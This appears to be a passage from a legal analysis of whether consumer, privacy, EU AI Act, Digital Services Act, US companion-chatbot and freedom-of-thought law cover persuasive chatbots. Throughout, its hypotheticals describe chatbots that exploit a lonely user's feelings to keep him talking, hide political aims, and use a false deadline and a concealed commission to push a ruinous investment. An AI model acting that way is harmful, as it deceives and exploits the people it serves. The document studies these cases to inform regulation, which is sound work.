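Consumer protection law does much less to protect beliefs. Suppose two chatbots, one discussing football and the other immigration, use the same plea to keep Neil talking for an extra hour. He makes the same transactional decision in both cases, so the company commits the same violation whether or not his politics change. A third chatbot changes his mind about immigration in ten minutes and doesn't press him to stay, so there is no transaction to complain about. Limiting the pleas might reduce how much political argument Neil hears, but it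 wouldn't protect how he forms an opinion.

Religious and personal beliefs raise the same difficulty. A chatbot might gradually persuade a grieving woman to join a strict church and give it a tenth of her income. Because the money goes to the church, her donations are hard to connect to a commercial practice unless the church paid for the persuasion or the chatbot company was promoting something of its own. If the chatbot instead convinced her that her sister had never loved her, she might lose that relationship without paying anyone.

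Regulators could broaden the definition of "transaction" to include adopting a belief, but by the same reasoning, a newspaper's readers would count as buyers of its opinions, and a consumer agency would have to judge political arguments.

### Hidden political aims

Deception law provides a narrower way to reach political influence, which applies when a company misdescribes what its chatbot is for. On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers towards ideological objectives. The proposal starts from the companies' advertising. National Law Review's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026) explains that a company that promises accurate or objective answers may lead consumers to expect the best answer the system can give. If the company has secretly given the system another aim, that promise may be deceptive.

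The tailored chatbot could fall within this policy. Suppose its maker advertises impartial answers but has instructed it to win support for a tax cut. The promise is a representation, the hidden instruction makes it misleading, and impartiality is likely to matter to someone choosing a chatbot for news. Even if every fact it gave Neil was true, he would have a different product from the one the company described, and the FTC would not need to prove that he changed his mind.

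The company could probably avoid liability by disclosing its aim. In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC accepts that truthful statements about a model's aims may prevent deception. Disclosure would give Neil a chance to discount the arguments or choose another chatbot. The influence would no longer be hidden, but the chatbot could still use his fear of debt to persuade him. The policy also does not obviously cover Neil's original chatbot, whose maker had no political aim to disclose.

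The proposal came after President Trump ordered the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter AI models' "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) used Colorado's AI law as its example of a state imposing ideological objectives. An agency can check whether a company gave its model a secret instruction without deciding what taxes should be. Avoiding such policy judgments will be harder if the agency starts from its own view of the accurate answer, because many questions about tax and immigration have no agreed answer. The public could comment until July 31, and even a final policy statement would not bind the courts.

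## Does privacy law protect against the use of personal data to persuade?

Privacy law might stop the tailored chatbot from exploiting Neil's fear of debt, even if its maker had disclosed the chatbot's political aim. Modern privacy statutes control how organisations collect personal data, whom they disclose it to and what they use it for.

A chatbot can persuade someone without doing anything that privacy statutes were mainly written to prevent. Suppose Neil opens a companion app for the first time and types that the flat is quiet and nobody has rung since Sunday. The company has no file on him, has bought no data and tells nobody what he wrote. But the model can infer from his message that he is probably lonely, and its next reply can be warmer and make it harder for him to leave the conversation. Neil had just supplied all the information this required, and he wanted the chatbot to take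 it into account.

*Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes research in which users routinely told chatbots about mental health struggles, money problems and relationship trouble. Models can also infer a person's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary text that mentions none of these. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that only 5.8% dealt with this kind of inference, while almost half dealt with models leaking their training data.

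Even a complete ban on using personal data might not make chatbots much less persuasive, since personalisation added little in Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments. An app that sends every user the same plea to stay uses no information about Neil.

### European data protection and a lonely user

Suppose Neil lives in the EU and the app he types to labels him as lonely and softens its tone. A few weeks later, on the evenings when he seems loneliest, it starts sending him emotional pleas to stay. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers what Neil types if the company can link it to him, and it also covers the inference that he is lonely.

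Under the rule on purpose limitation, the company may collect data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not reuse it for an incompatible purpose. European regulators wrote in 2013 that "improving users' experience" is usually too vague to count as a purpose. Neil mentioned his quiet flat because he wanted comfort, so using it to keep him online looks like a different purpose. The softer tone is easier to defend, because the company can state in its privacy policy that it adapts replies to the user's mood.

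The company also needs a lawful basis, which here would be Neil's consent, its contract with him or its own legitimate interests. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can rely on a contract only for processing that is objectively indispensable to the service. Using data to respond to a user's mood may be indispensable to a companion service, but using it to plead with him is not. To rely on its own interests, the company would have to show that Neil's interests did not override them, which is difficult when it is exploiting his loneliness. It could also ask for his consent, which he might well give.

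Privacy law gives extra protection to some data, including data about health and political opinions. Loneliness is not covered, though depression would be. Neil's remarks about immigration are covered, so the company would generally need his explicit consent to process them. But the rule only restricts processing, so if he agrees that the chatbot may use his political opinions to discuss the news with him, the rule does not stop it from changing those opinions over the next ten months.

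Labelling Neil as lonely is profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their interests or behaviour. The GDPR doesn't forbid profiling in itself. Article 22 restricts decisions that a system makes without human involvement, but only if they have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, as when a bank's software refuses a loan. The effect of choosing a gentler sentence falls well short of that. Under regulators' guidance, targeted advertising can be significant enough in some cases, depending partly on whether it exploits known vulnerabilities, so hundreds of well-timed pleas might qualify, but only if someone treated them as a single decision.

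The GDPR's requirement that processing be fair is more promising. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, says in its guidelines on data protection by design that companies should not exploit people's needs or vulnerabilities. That describes the timed pleas well, and a regulator could apply it without deciding whether Neil was manipulated or what he ought to believe. But this would be a broad reading of the general word "fair", and a company could reasonably object that nobody had told it when comforting a user becomes exploitation.

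### What Italy punished Replika for

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, came close to addressing this question. Its emergency order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), barred the American company Luka from processing Italian users' data through its companion app Replika. The order cited risks to emotionally vulnerable people as well as children. Luka advertised that Replika could improve users' mood, and the order stated that "actions on an individual's mood" could increase those risks. It also listed the rule on sensitive data among those Luka had apparently broken.

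The Garante's final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), was much narrower. It found that in February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for each of its uses of data, had published an inadequate privacy policy and had not checked users' ages. According to the Garante's press release *AI*, the fine was €5 million and an appeal was pending. None of the breaches concerned what Replika said to adults or how it influenced them.

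Luka argued that users gave explicit consent by spontaneously telling Replika about their health or sex lives. The argument is weak because telling a companion about depression doesn't mean agreeing to every use of that fact, but the decision did not rule on it. Luka also denied that it profiled users or made automated decisions with significant effects. The Garante accepted that Luka made no such decisions, and criticised its privacy policy for giving users the "unfounded belief" that it did.

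The decision also describes how Luka trained its model on users' reactions to replies, such as "love" or "meaningless", and on snippets of conversation from which it had removed names and other identifiers. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data, so a company could learn from a million anonymous users which replies keep lonely people talking, and then use those replies on Neil. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

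A court in Rome annulled Italy's larger fine, €15 million against OpenAI, in March 2026, almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) points out that the Garante's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 still led OpenAI to add a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training within weeks. Data regulators can evidently change a product quickly, but so far they have changed what companies tell users and who can use their products more than how chatbots persuade.

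European law does make it easier to claim compensation for distress. Austria's postal company used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings, and a man sued for €1,000 because it had linked him to a party he found offensive. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR alone does not entitle someone to compensation, but that a claimant who proves non-material damage need not show that it was serious. Neil might recover something for his distress at learning that an app had labelled him lonely. His change of politics causes him no distress, so he would have to persuade a court that the change itself was damage.

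### Advertising based on conversations

Privacy law is better suited to advertising, because a company that uses a conversation to sell something is using it for a second purpose. Meta announced in October 2025 that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise posts and advertisements. The change did not initially apply in the EU or the United Kingdom, which suggests that data protection law made some difference. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to choose advertisements.

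OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It matched them to the subject of the conversation and, unless users turned personalisation off, to earlier chats. It promised to label advertisements, keep them separate from answers and not show them near sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics. It also promised not to give advertisers users' conversations, but that promise only covers disclosure. If Neil mentions that he is moving to a smaller flat, OpenAI can use that to choose which sofa advertisement to show him without telling the furniture company about the move.

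Excluding sensitive subjects gives limited protection because a model can infer them from other information. If Neil asks for recipes for one at midnight, five nights a week, a model could easily guess that he is lonely, even though he has not discussed his mental health.

The EU has stricter rules for political advertising. Since October 2025, anyone who uses personal data to target political advertisements online has needed the person's explicit consent for that purpose. They also may not profile people using sensitive data such as political opinions. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU rather than comply. These rules might apply if a party paid the tailored chatbot's maker to promote the tax cut, but they would not apply to Neil's original chatbot, because nobody paid for it to change his mind.

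### Why intangible harm fails in federal court

The United States has no general privacy statute like the GDPR. Congress could pass one that let people sue companies for using their confidences to persuade them, but many users still could not sue in federal court, where the Constitution requires plaintiffs to have suffered a concrete harm.

The credit agency TransUnion wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. Sergio Ramirez found out when a car dealer refused to sell him a car. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people under a federal statute that requires credit agencies to take care over accuracy. In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only those concretely harmed could seek damages (SCOTUSblog, *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*). The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action*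 reports that only 1,853 of them had standing, the right to sue. These were the people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but nobody outside the company had seen it.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a harm had a "close relationship" to one that American courts have traditionally accepted. The traditional privacy harms include prying into someone's private affairs and publicising them. Neil's chatbot did neither, because he told it about his divorce himself and it told nobody. Federal appeals courts have accepted a single unwanted text message as a concrete harm because it resembles an intrusion into the home. An alert sent after Neil had asked not to receive any might also qualify, but a persuasive reply in a conversation he started probably would not. Changing someone's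 opinion with true statements has no obvious counterpart among the traditional harms.

The law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove argue in *Standing and Privacy Harms* that the Court has in effect nullified private lawsuits as a way to enforce many privacy laws. State courts need not follow the federal rule, though Citron and Solove warn that the rule tends to influence them. The ruling also doesn't stop regulators from enforcing privacy statutes.

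### Why limits on persuasive data are risky

A statute that avoided the standing problem could still violate the First Amendment under *Sorrell v. IMS Health*. Pharmacies sold data companies records of what each doctor prescribed, and the companies analysed them for drug manufacturers. A sales representative could then visit a doctor already knowing which drugs the doctor favoured. Vermont barred manufacturers from using the records for marketing unless the doctor consented, but allowed other uses such as research. Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc* explains that one federal appeals court had upheld similar laws in Maine and New Hampshire as limits on conduct, while another had struck down Vermont's as a limit on speech.

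In *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6–3 to strike down Vermont's law limiting data mining for pharmaceutical marketing. The Court held that the law burdened speech based on its content and speaker, which justified close scrutiny even if the records were "a mere commodity". Vermont had objected that the data made sales visits too effective. Corn-Revere (2011), in *Supreme Court Invalidates Vermont Law Limiting Data Mining for Pharmaceutical "Detailing"*, reads the decision as upholding the principle that government can't restrict commercial speech for being too persuasive. Justice Breyer, dissenting, saw the law as ordinary regulation of business.

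A law against using a person's confidences to make political arguments more persuasive looks much like Vermont's law, but it would restrict political speech, which has stronger protection than marketing. The use of the data would also be harder to separate from the speech. Vermont regulated records that pharmacies held, but a chatbot uses what Neil has just said to compose its answer, so restricting that use would restrict what the chatbot can say.

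The ruling leaves some room for broader privacy laws. The Court suggested that Vermont might have defended a law that kept the records confidential except in a few well-justified circumstances. By analogy, a legislature could require companion apps to delete what users confide after 30 days, regardless of how the company wanted to use it, unless the user chose to keep it. Such a law would reduce the information the chatbot had about Neil in August, but the chatbot could still use a remark he made that evening.

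### Stretching privacy to cover manipulation

Some scholars have tried to make privacy law fit manipulation better. Calo's *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) starts from the idea that companies profit from predictable mistakes, as when a shop charges $9.99 because customers read it as closer to $9 than $10. Calo argues that digital commerce can adapt to each customer, as a good salesperson does, while reaching millions of people, as advertising does. He calls this "the systemization of the personal". For example, a company can find out when a particular dieter is least able to resist a doughnut and text him an offer then.

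Calo would have the law intervene only where a company's incentives clearly diverge from its customer's, rather than punish every website that adapts to its visitors. He imagines a firm that raises the price of flowers because it knows the buyer has just quarrelled with her spouse. This test works well for attention capture, because a company that earns more the longer Neil stays has an incentive to keep him online when he wants to sleep. It works badly for belief shaping, because the company behind Neil's original chatbot gained nothing when he changed party. Vladeck (2014), in *Digital Marketing, Consumer Protection, and the First Amendment*, calls Calo's arguments powerful but suggests that regulators may already have the authority they need.

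Citron and Solove go further in their 2022 article *Privacy Harms*. Among the injuries that privacy violations cause, they include physical, economic, reputational and other harms, as well as autonomy harms such as manipulation, coercion and the loss of control over one's data. On this view, the company would have harmed Neil by using what it knew about him to steer his choices, even if he didn't lose money or fall ill.

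One objection is that if privacy harm included any use of personal information to influence someone, it would cover nearly everything. A sister who knows her brother is lonely and chooses her words accordingly would be causing a privacy harm, as would a doctor who uses blunt warnings with the patients she knows respond to them. In a 2011 article, Calo tried to limit privacy harm by defining part of it as the unanticipated or coerced use of information against a person. This definition excludes the sister and the doctor. But once a company announces that it adapts its arguments to each user, the use is no longer unanticipated.

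Privacy is also too narrow a concept to cover all manipulation. Suppose one app shows Neil a message pleading with him to stay because it has inferred that he is lonely, and another shows the same message to everybody. Both keep him up for an extra half-hour, but only the first uses his data. Calling manipulation a privacy harm is most useful when the influence depends on secret knowledge of the person, as when an app uses what it has inferred about someone to time its messages, because in other cases the data has little to do with the harm.

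### Is a conversation neural data?

Some legislatures have extended privacy law to brain data. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy statutes in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Chile had already amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information derived from it.

Chile's Supreme Court applied that amendment in August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator, had bought a headset from the American company Emotiv that records the brain's electrical activity. Emotiv stored his recordings on its servers, and Girardi said he could not export them without a paid licence. The company said it used only anonymised data for research. The court held that such research required his specific consent, ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

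Typed conversation almost certainly falls outside the American laws on neural data. California's law covers information generated by measuring nervous system activity and expressly excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. Chile's wording is looser, but an argument that it covers everything Neil types because typing derives from brain activity would also apply to a letter or a shopping list. The Emotiv ruling concerned recordings of brain activity.

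In MediaLaws' *When the brain is the target*, Alessandro Mantelero argues against this focus on devices. He describes addictive chatbots and social networks as close to neurotechnology because their design targets the way the brain works, even without touching it, and he therefore wants stronger protection for users. He acknowledges that the law would need a threshold because many things affect the brain, but he thinks cases of addiction or death clearly meet it. Neil's change of politics would not meet it just because his brain changed, since learning anything changes the brain.

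Still, the line between neural and other data is hard to justify from Neil's point of view. If a companion app used readings from a headset he wore to detect that he was lonely, California would treat those readings as sensitive data. The neural data rules would not apply if the app inferred his loneliness from his messages and made the same plea, even though the messages might well have revealed more.

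## Do laws written for manipulative AI close the gaps?

The EU's AI Act would treat a companion app's plea the same way whether the app detected Neil's loneliness from a headset or from his messages. Its ban on manipulation depends on how an AI system affects people's decisions and how much harm results, not on the kind of data it uses. American states have written narrower laws for companion chatbots, and most of these laws require reminders and crisis procedures.

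### What the EU ban requires

The bans in Article 5 of the Act have applied since February 2, 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. Article 5(1)(a) forbids companies to supply or use an AI system that meets four conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
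3. They do this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that the person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

In February 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines that explain each condition. They do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice will ultimately decide what the conditions mean.

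According to the guidelines, manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make someone easier to influence. The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, so an open plea to stay could count, although Susser and colleagues would not call it manipulation.

The ban also does not require anyone to intend the manipulation. The Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative behaviour from its training data, or because human raters reward it. The ban could therefore cover a plea that emerged from automated testing. But it exempts incidental manipulative behaviour if the company has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. A company that looks for such pleas and trains its model not to make them is therefore more likely to qualify for the exception than one that never checks.

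Under the guidelines, a person making an informed decision should understand the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their own behaviour. Hardly any chatbot user knows all that, so the condition would cover much ordinary influence if the impairment did not also have to be substantial. Regulators normally consider the average member of the affected group, but may consider a particular person when the manipulation is highly personalised.

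Significant harm means a serious effect on someone's physical or mental health, or on their finances. Small harms to one person can add up. The Commission notes that psychological harm may build up unnoticed, and that brief, reversible effects matter more if they happen often. It also lists insomnia among the physical problems that addictive design can cause. Neil's lost hour of sleep is therefore more likely to count as significant after 200 nights than after one, especially if it has made him ill.

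Small harms to many people are less likely to be enough. The number of people affected is relevant, but the guidelines still require the effect on each individual to be "material and significant". Ten million users might together lose 80 million hours a year to pleas without any one of them being significantly harmed.

A separate ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but regulators do not have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. Neil is unlikely to qualify. The Commission says loneliness does not count as a specific social situation because anyone may experience it, though exploiting it could still fall under Article 5(1)(a). Fear of debt probably doesn't count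 either, although over-indebtedness may.

### A ruinous investment

Suppose Neil lives in the EU and has €40,000 in savings. Over three weeks, his companion chatbot tells him that a new cryptocurrency will free him from worrying about money. It never mentions that the company running it earns a commission on each sale. One night it tells him, falsely, that the offer closes at midnight and that it would be hurt to see him miss out. He invests €38,000 and loses nearly all of it.

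This case probably meets all four conditions. The chatbot used Neil's attachment to it, gave him a false deadline, and concealed the commission. These tactics impaired his ability to judge the investment, and he presumably would not have invested without them. Losing almost all his savings is significant financial harm. The guidelines give a similar example of a chatbot that exploits emotional dependency to push people into very harmful financial decisions.

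The result could change if the chatbot had instead invented a figure for past returns by mistake. The Commission says such errors may not count as deceptive techniques, particularly if the company has warned users about them, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive uses. This exception would probably cover a general assistant that gets one figure wrong, but a company that sells its chatbot as a financial adviser would have a weaker case.

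The ban also does not cover lawful persuasion, even when it leads to a bad investment. The guidelines describe lawful persuasion as giving people relevant and accurate information, being open about the system's objectives and leaving them able to decide for themselves. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. If the chatbot had disclosed the commission and explained that Neil could lose everything, the company would probably have complied with the Act even if he had still lost the €38,000.

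Fraud and consumer law already cover much of this case. But a regulator enforcing the AI Act would not have to prove that anyone at the company knew the deadline was false. It could also act before Neil lost any money, since the harm only has to be reasonably likely.

### A gradual change of politics

Suppose the tailored chatbot spends ten months playing on Neil's fear of debt with accurate but one-sided arguments for lower taxes, and he changes party.

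A regulator could reasonably argue that the chatbot's technique is manipulative, because the guidelines give tailoring persuasive messages to an individual's vulnerabilities as an example of manipulation. The chatbot also does not fit their description of lawful persuasion if it hides its objective. The Commission expressly includes forming opinions and beliefs in the decision-making that a system may impair. The Act still requires a decision that Neil would not otherwise have made, but his vote could be that decision.

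Causation would be easier to establish than in a civil claim. The regulator would need to show only a plausible link between the technique and its likely effect, and could rely on scientific studies without proving what happened to Neil. But the best study of covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use, by Velez and colleagues, found almost no effect.

Even with better evidence, the case would probably fail for lack of significant harm. Voting for a different party does not damage Neil's health or finances. A regulator could argue that the tax cut would leave him worse off by reducing public services, but it would then be deciding a political dispute. The guidelines mention broader harm to society, including to democracy, but mainly as something that can compound harm to individuals. One of their examples is a chatbot that uses migrants' discontent to push them towards extremist views, including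 violence against part of the population. Those views threaten other people's safety, whereas millions of voters share Neil's new opinions.

The ban is even less likely to cover his original chatbot, because nobody gave it a political aim and it may have used no manipulative technique.

### Does accurate but misleading output escape?

Li and colleagues argue that the ban in Article 5(1)(a) misses output that is accurate but misleading, such as selective opinions and sycophantic answers. They say it covers only manipulation that is intentional, subliminal and appreciably harmful, whereas a language model can mislead people without anyone intending it to.

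The EU AI Act's prohibition covers manipulative and deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*. It applies to techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so an unplanned distortion can be enough. Accuracy is not a complete defence, because the Commission cites Court of Justice consumer cases which accept that correct information can mislead people if a business presents it in a distorting way.

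Li and colleagues have a better point about the word "purposefully", which describes the manipulative technique rather than its effect. A company could therefore argue that a technique its model picked up in training was not used purposefully. The Commission rejects this argument, but a court could accept it. Some lawyers read the ban even more narrowly. Privacy World (2025) interprets the guidelines as requiring a company to intend significant harm, which is hard to reconcile with the guidelines' statement that such intent is unnecessary.

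But Li and colleagues are right that much accurate yet misleading output will escape the law, mainly because of the harm threshold. Deleting "purposefully" would make it easier to act against unplanned pleas that made someone ill, but it wouldn't help with Neil's change of politics, because the regulator would still have to show that his new opinions had significantly harmed someone.

### Enforcement and amendments

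Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says regulators should interpret the bans narrowly, partly because the fines are so high. Neil could complain to the national authority that enforces the Act, but the Act itself would not give him compensation. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined a chatbot company for manipulation under Article 5.

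The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Those bans took effect on December 2. The amendments also give the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), which may matter for chatbots that operate in many countries. None of these changes extends the manipulation ban to political beliefs.

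### What the Digital Services Act adds

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, does not require significant harm. It forbids platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. A platform that repeatedly asked users to reconsider a choice they had made could break this rule even if no one suffered significant harm.

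However, Article 25 applies only to online platforms, which store what users provide and make it available to the public. A chatbot that composes private replies doesn't obviously do that. A companion app might count as a platform for part of its service, such as a gallery where users publish characters they have made, but private conversations with those characters would be harder to include. Li and colleagues also point out that Article 25 concerns the design of interfaces, not content that influences people while remaining accurate. A plea in a pop-up window looks like interface design, but it could be either design or content when a character makes it in conversation.

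Article 25 also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR covers. Consumer law covers much of what businesses do to influence their customers, so Article 25 applies to few practices. It will apply to even fewer if courts accept that staying on a service is a transactional decision.

A private chatbot that manipulates someone without causing significant harm can fall outside both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The AI Act applies to chatbots but requires significant harm. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act has no such requirement, but it usually won't apply to a private conversation.

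### American laws on companion chatbots

In *Chatbot laws* (2026), Eichen and Leong counted eleven American states with chatbot laws by June 2026. New York's and California's were already in force. Washington's and Oregon's will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). All four states' laws protect adults to some extent, and some add rules for minors.

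| State | When users must learn that they are talking to AI | Extra rules for minors | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | At the start and every three hours | None | The attorney general |
| California (SB 243) | If a reasonable person might think it is human, and every three hours for known minors | Reminders to take a break and limits on sexual content | Injured users |
| Washington (HB 2225) | At the start and every three hours, or every hour for minors | Limits on sexual content and manipulative engagement | Injured users and the attorney general |
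| Oregon (SB 1546) | If a reasonable person might think it is human, and every three hours for minors | Limits on sexual content and some engagement techniques | Injured users |

Each of these laws also requires a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) adds that Washington's and Georgia's procedures must cover self-harm related to eating disorders, while Connecticut's and Rhode Island's must cover threats to other people. These rules address some of the failures the Raines allege against OpenAI.

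Nebraska's and Idaho's chatbot laws will take effect on July 1, 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Arizona's governor, however, vetoed a companion chatbot bill in June 2026.

Whether Neil has any protection depends first on whether his chatbot counts as a companion. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* explains that California and Washington define companion chatbots by what they can do, while Oregon's definition depends more on how they behave and exempts more systems. Neil first used his chatbot for help with a parking fine, and later for company at eleven at night. A definition based on capability could cover it from the start, while one based on behaviour might cover it only if it did things like asking unprompted questions about his feelings. Most state laws also exempt systems whose main purpose is not companionship, such as business tools and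 virtual assistants.

If Neil's chatbot does count, the reminders will not help him much. Suppose he lives in New York and talks to it from nine until half past eleven. He gets a notice at nine and goes to bed before the next one is due. He also already knows that he is talking to software, as did the people in Lin and colleagues' voter experiments, some of whom still changed their minds. Reminders can correct a false belief that the chatbot is human, but they don't reveal why the chatbot used a particular argument or kept him talking.

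### Rules against fostering dependence

California considered going further with an earlier version of SB 243, which would have required companies to take steps to prevent companion chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more. According to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, some users reported intense emotional dependency on companion chatbots, and others had been encouraged to harm themselves or withdraw from real relationships. Legislators removed the provision before passing the bill. FIRE had objected that SB 243 targeted "rewarding" features without defining them, so developers would have to guess which speech was off-limits. Courts call this defect vagueness, and it can make a law unconstitutional.

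Washington's law is much more specific. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from using "manipulative engagement techniques" on minors. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes examples that include mimicking a romantic relationship and asking for gifts or purchases as though the relationship depended on them. The statute also lists excessive praise meant to foster attachment. Another example on its list is simulated loneliness or guilt when a user tries to leave, which closely describes the pleading chatbot.

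Such a rule avoids some of the difficulties other laws have with the plea, because the state can act without proof that the plea kept the child online for a certain time or that the child fell ill. A regulator could check the chatbot's replies to goodbyes against the statute. "Excessive praise" is harder to judge, because the right amount of encouragement for a shy fourteen-year-old is a matter of opinion.

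But this part of Washington's law does not protect adults, even though De Freitas and colleagues showed that the same tactics work on them. The law may also help children less in court than it seems to. According to Mondaq, private claims go through the state's consumer protection act, which allows actual damages that a court can increase up to threefold, subject to a cap of $25,000. That act requires an injury to the claimant's "business or property", so a teenager who bought a gift to keep the relationship going could sue for the price, but one who stayed up late because the chatbot sounded lonely might have no private claim.

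California and Oregon set minimum damages of $1,000 for each violation, so users don't have to put an exact value on their losses, but they still have to show that a violation injured them. Neil already knew his chatbot was AI, so if the company failed to give him a required notice saying so, he would struggle to explain how the omission hurt him. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* lists New York as another state that allows private suits, but New York's 2025 law is enforced by the attorney general.

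### Will these laws survive in court?

No court appears to have ruled on whether a companion chatbot law is constitutional, but similar rules for social media are already being challenged. On November 13, 2026, NetChoice sued New York over a law that will require social media companies to display mental health warnings. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, describes the warnings as messages scripted by the state to discourage people from using the sites. A court has blocked a similar requirement in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

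Requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is AI should be easier to defend. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), the Supreme Court gave states more freedom to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services in advertising. It is a fact that a chatbot is software, whereas scientists disagree about how much harm social media causes. The companies could reply that a conversation isn't an advertisement and that hourly reminders burden it heavily. That reply is partly convincing, particularly for fiction, where repeated reminders that a character is software spoil the story.

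Washington's rule on simulated loneliness is more open to a free-speech challenge because it restricts what the chatbot may say. After *Chiles*, the state can't avoid that problem by calling the replies harmful conduct. It could argue that the rule narrowly protects children from a tactic with measurable effects. A court might accept that argument for a ban on specific tactics but reject a general ban on encouraging emotional dependence, which could cover any comforting answer.

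The federal government may also challenge state laws. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to curb state regulation of AI and set up a litigation task force in the Justice Department, the ABA Journal reports. The law firm Baker Botts says that the order exempts child safety protections and that only Congress or a federal court, not the order itself, can override state law. The firm considers laws covering users of all ages, such as Oregon's, more vulnerable to a federal challenge than laws that focus on children.

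## Could a right to freedom of thought supply the protection?

International human rights law protects freedom of thought, the right to form and hold thoughts without interference. Laws on chatbots mostly do not protect thought itself. The right covers political opinions, and Neil might not have to show that his new opinions had damaged his health or finances. But courts have hardly ever applied the right, and apparently never to a chatbot.

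### What the treaties protect

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, gives everyone "the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion". Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights uses the same words. Both articles let governments restrict the freedom to "manifest" a religion or belief, for reasons such as public safety, but neither mentions restricting thought. O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues (2023) report in *The right to freedom of thought* that most scholars therefore consider the right absolute. The Covenant also forbids governments from suspending Article 18 in a national emergency.

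Expression has weaker protection than thought because it affects other people. The state may not punish Neil for privately wishing that somebody would burn down the tax office, since the wish harms no one, but it may punish him for urging a crowd to do it.

The human rights barrister Susie Alegre divides the right into three parts: people may keep their thoughts private, nobody may penalise them for their thoughts, and nobody may manipulate their thoughts. If a government department searched Neil's chats to find out how he votes, it would threaten his privacy of thought. If it then sacked him, it would be penalising him for his thoughts. Persuasive AI mainly raises the question of manipulation.

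Ahmed Shaheed wrote the UN's first detailed account of the right, *Freedom of thought* (2021), while he was its independent expert on freedom of religion or belief. He adds a possible duty on states to create conditions in which people can think freely, for example through education and varied sources of information. He also separates manipulation from coercion, which uses force or threats, and from direct alteration of the brain. The right allows ordinary persuasion. The Covenant's drafters said that its ban on coercion "should not be construed as applying to moral or intellectual persuasion".

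Shaheed suggests four factors for deciding whether an influence is manipulative. The table shows how they apply to the tailored chatbot, the pleading chatbot and the ordinary one that Neil actually used.

| Factor | Tailored chatbot | Pleading chatbot | Neil's original chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and informed consent | He agreed to talk, but not to secret targeting | He had said goodnight | He asked for its answers |
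| Concealment | It hides its aim and how it selects arguments | The plea is open | It has no political aim to hide |
| Unequal power, used to promote one view | Yes | The company has power but promotes no view | The company has power but promotes no view |
| Harm | Depends on one's politics | Lost sleep | Depends on one's politics |

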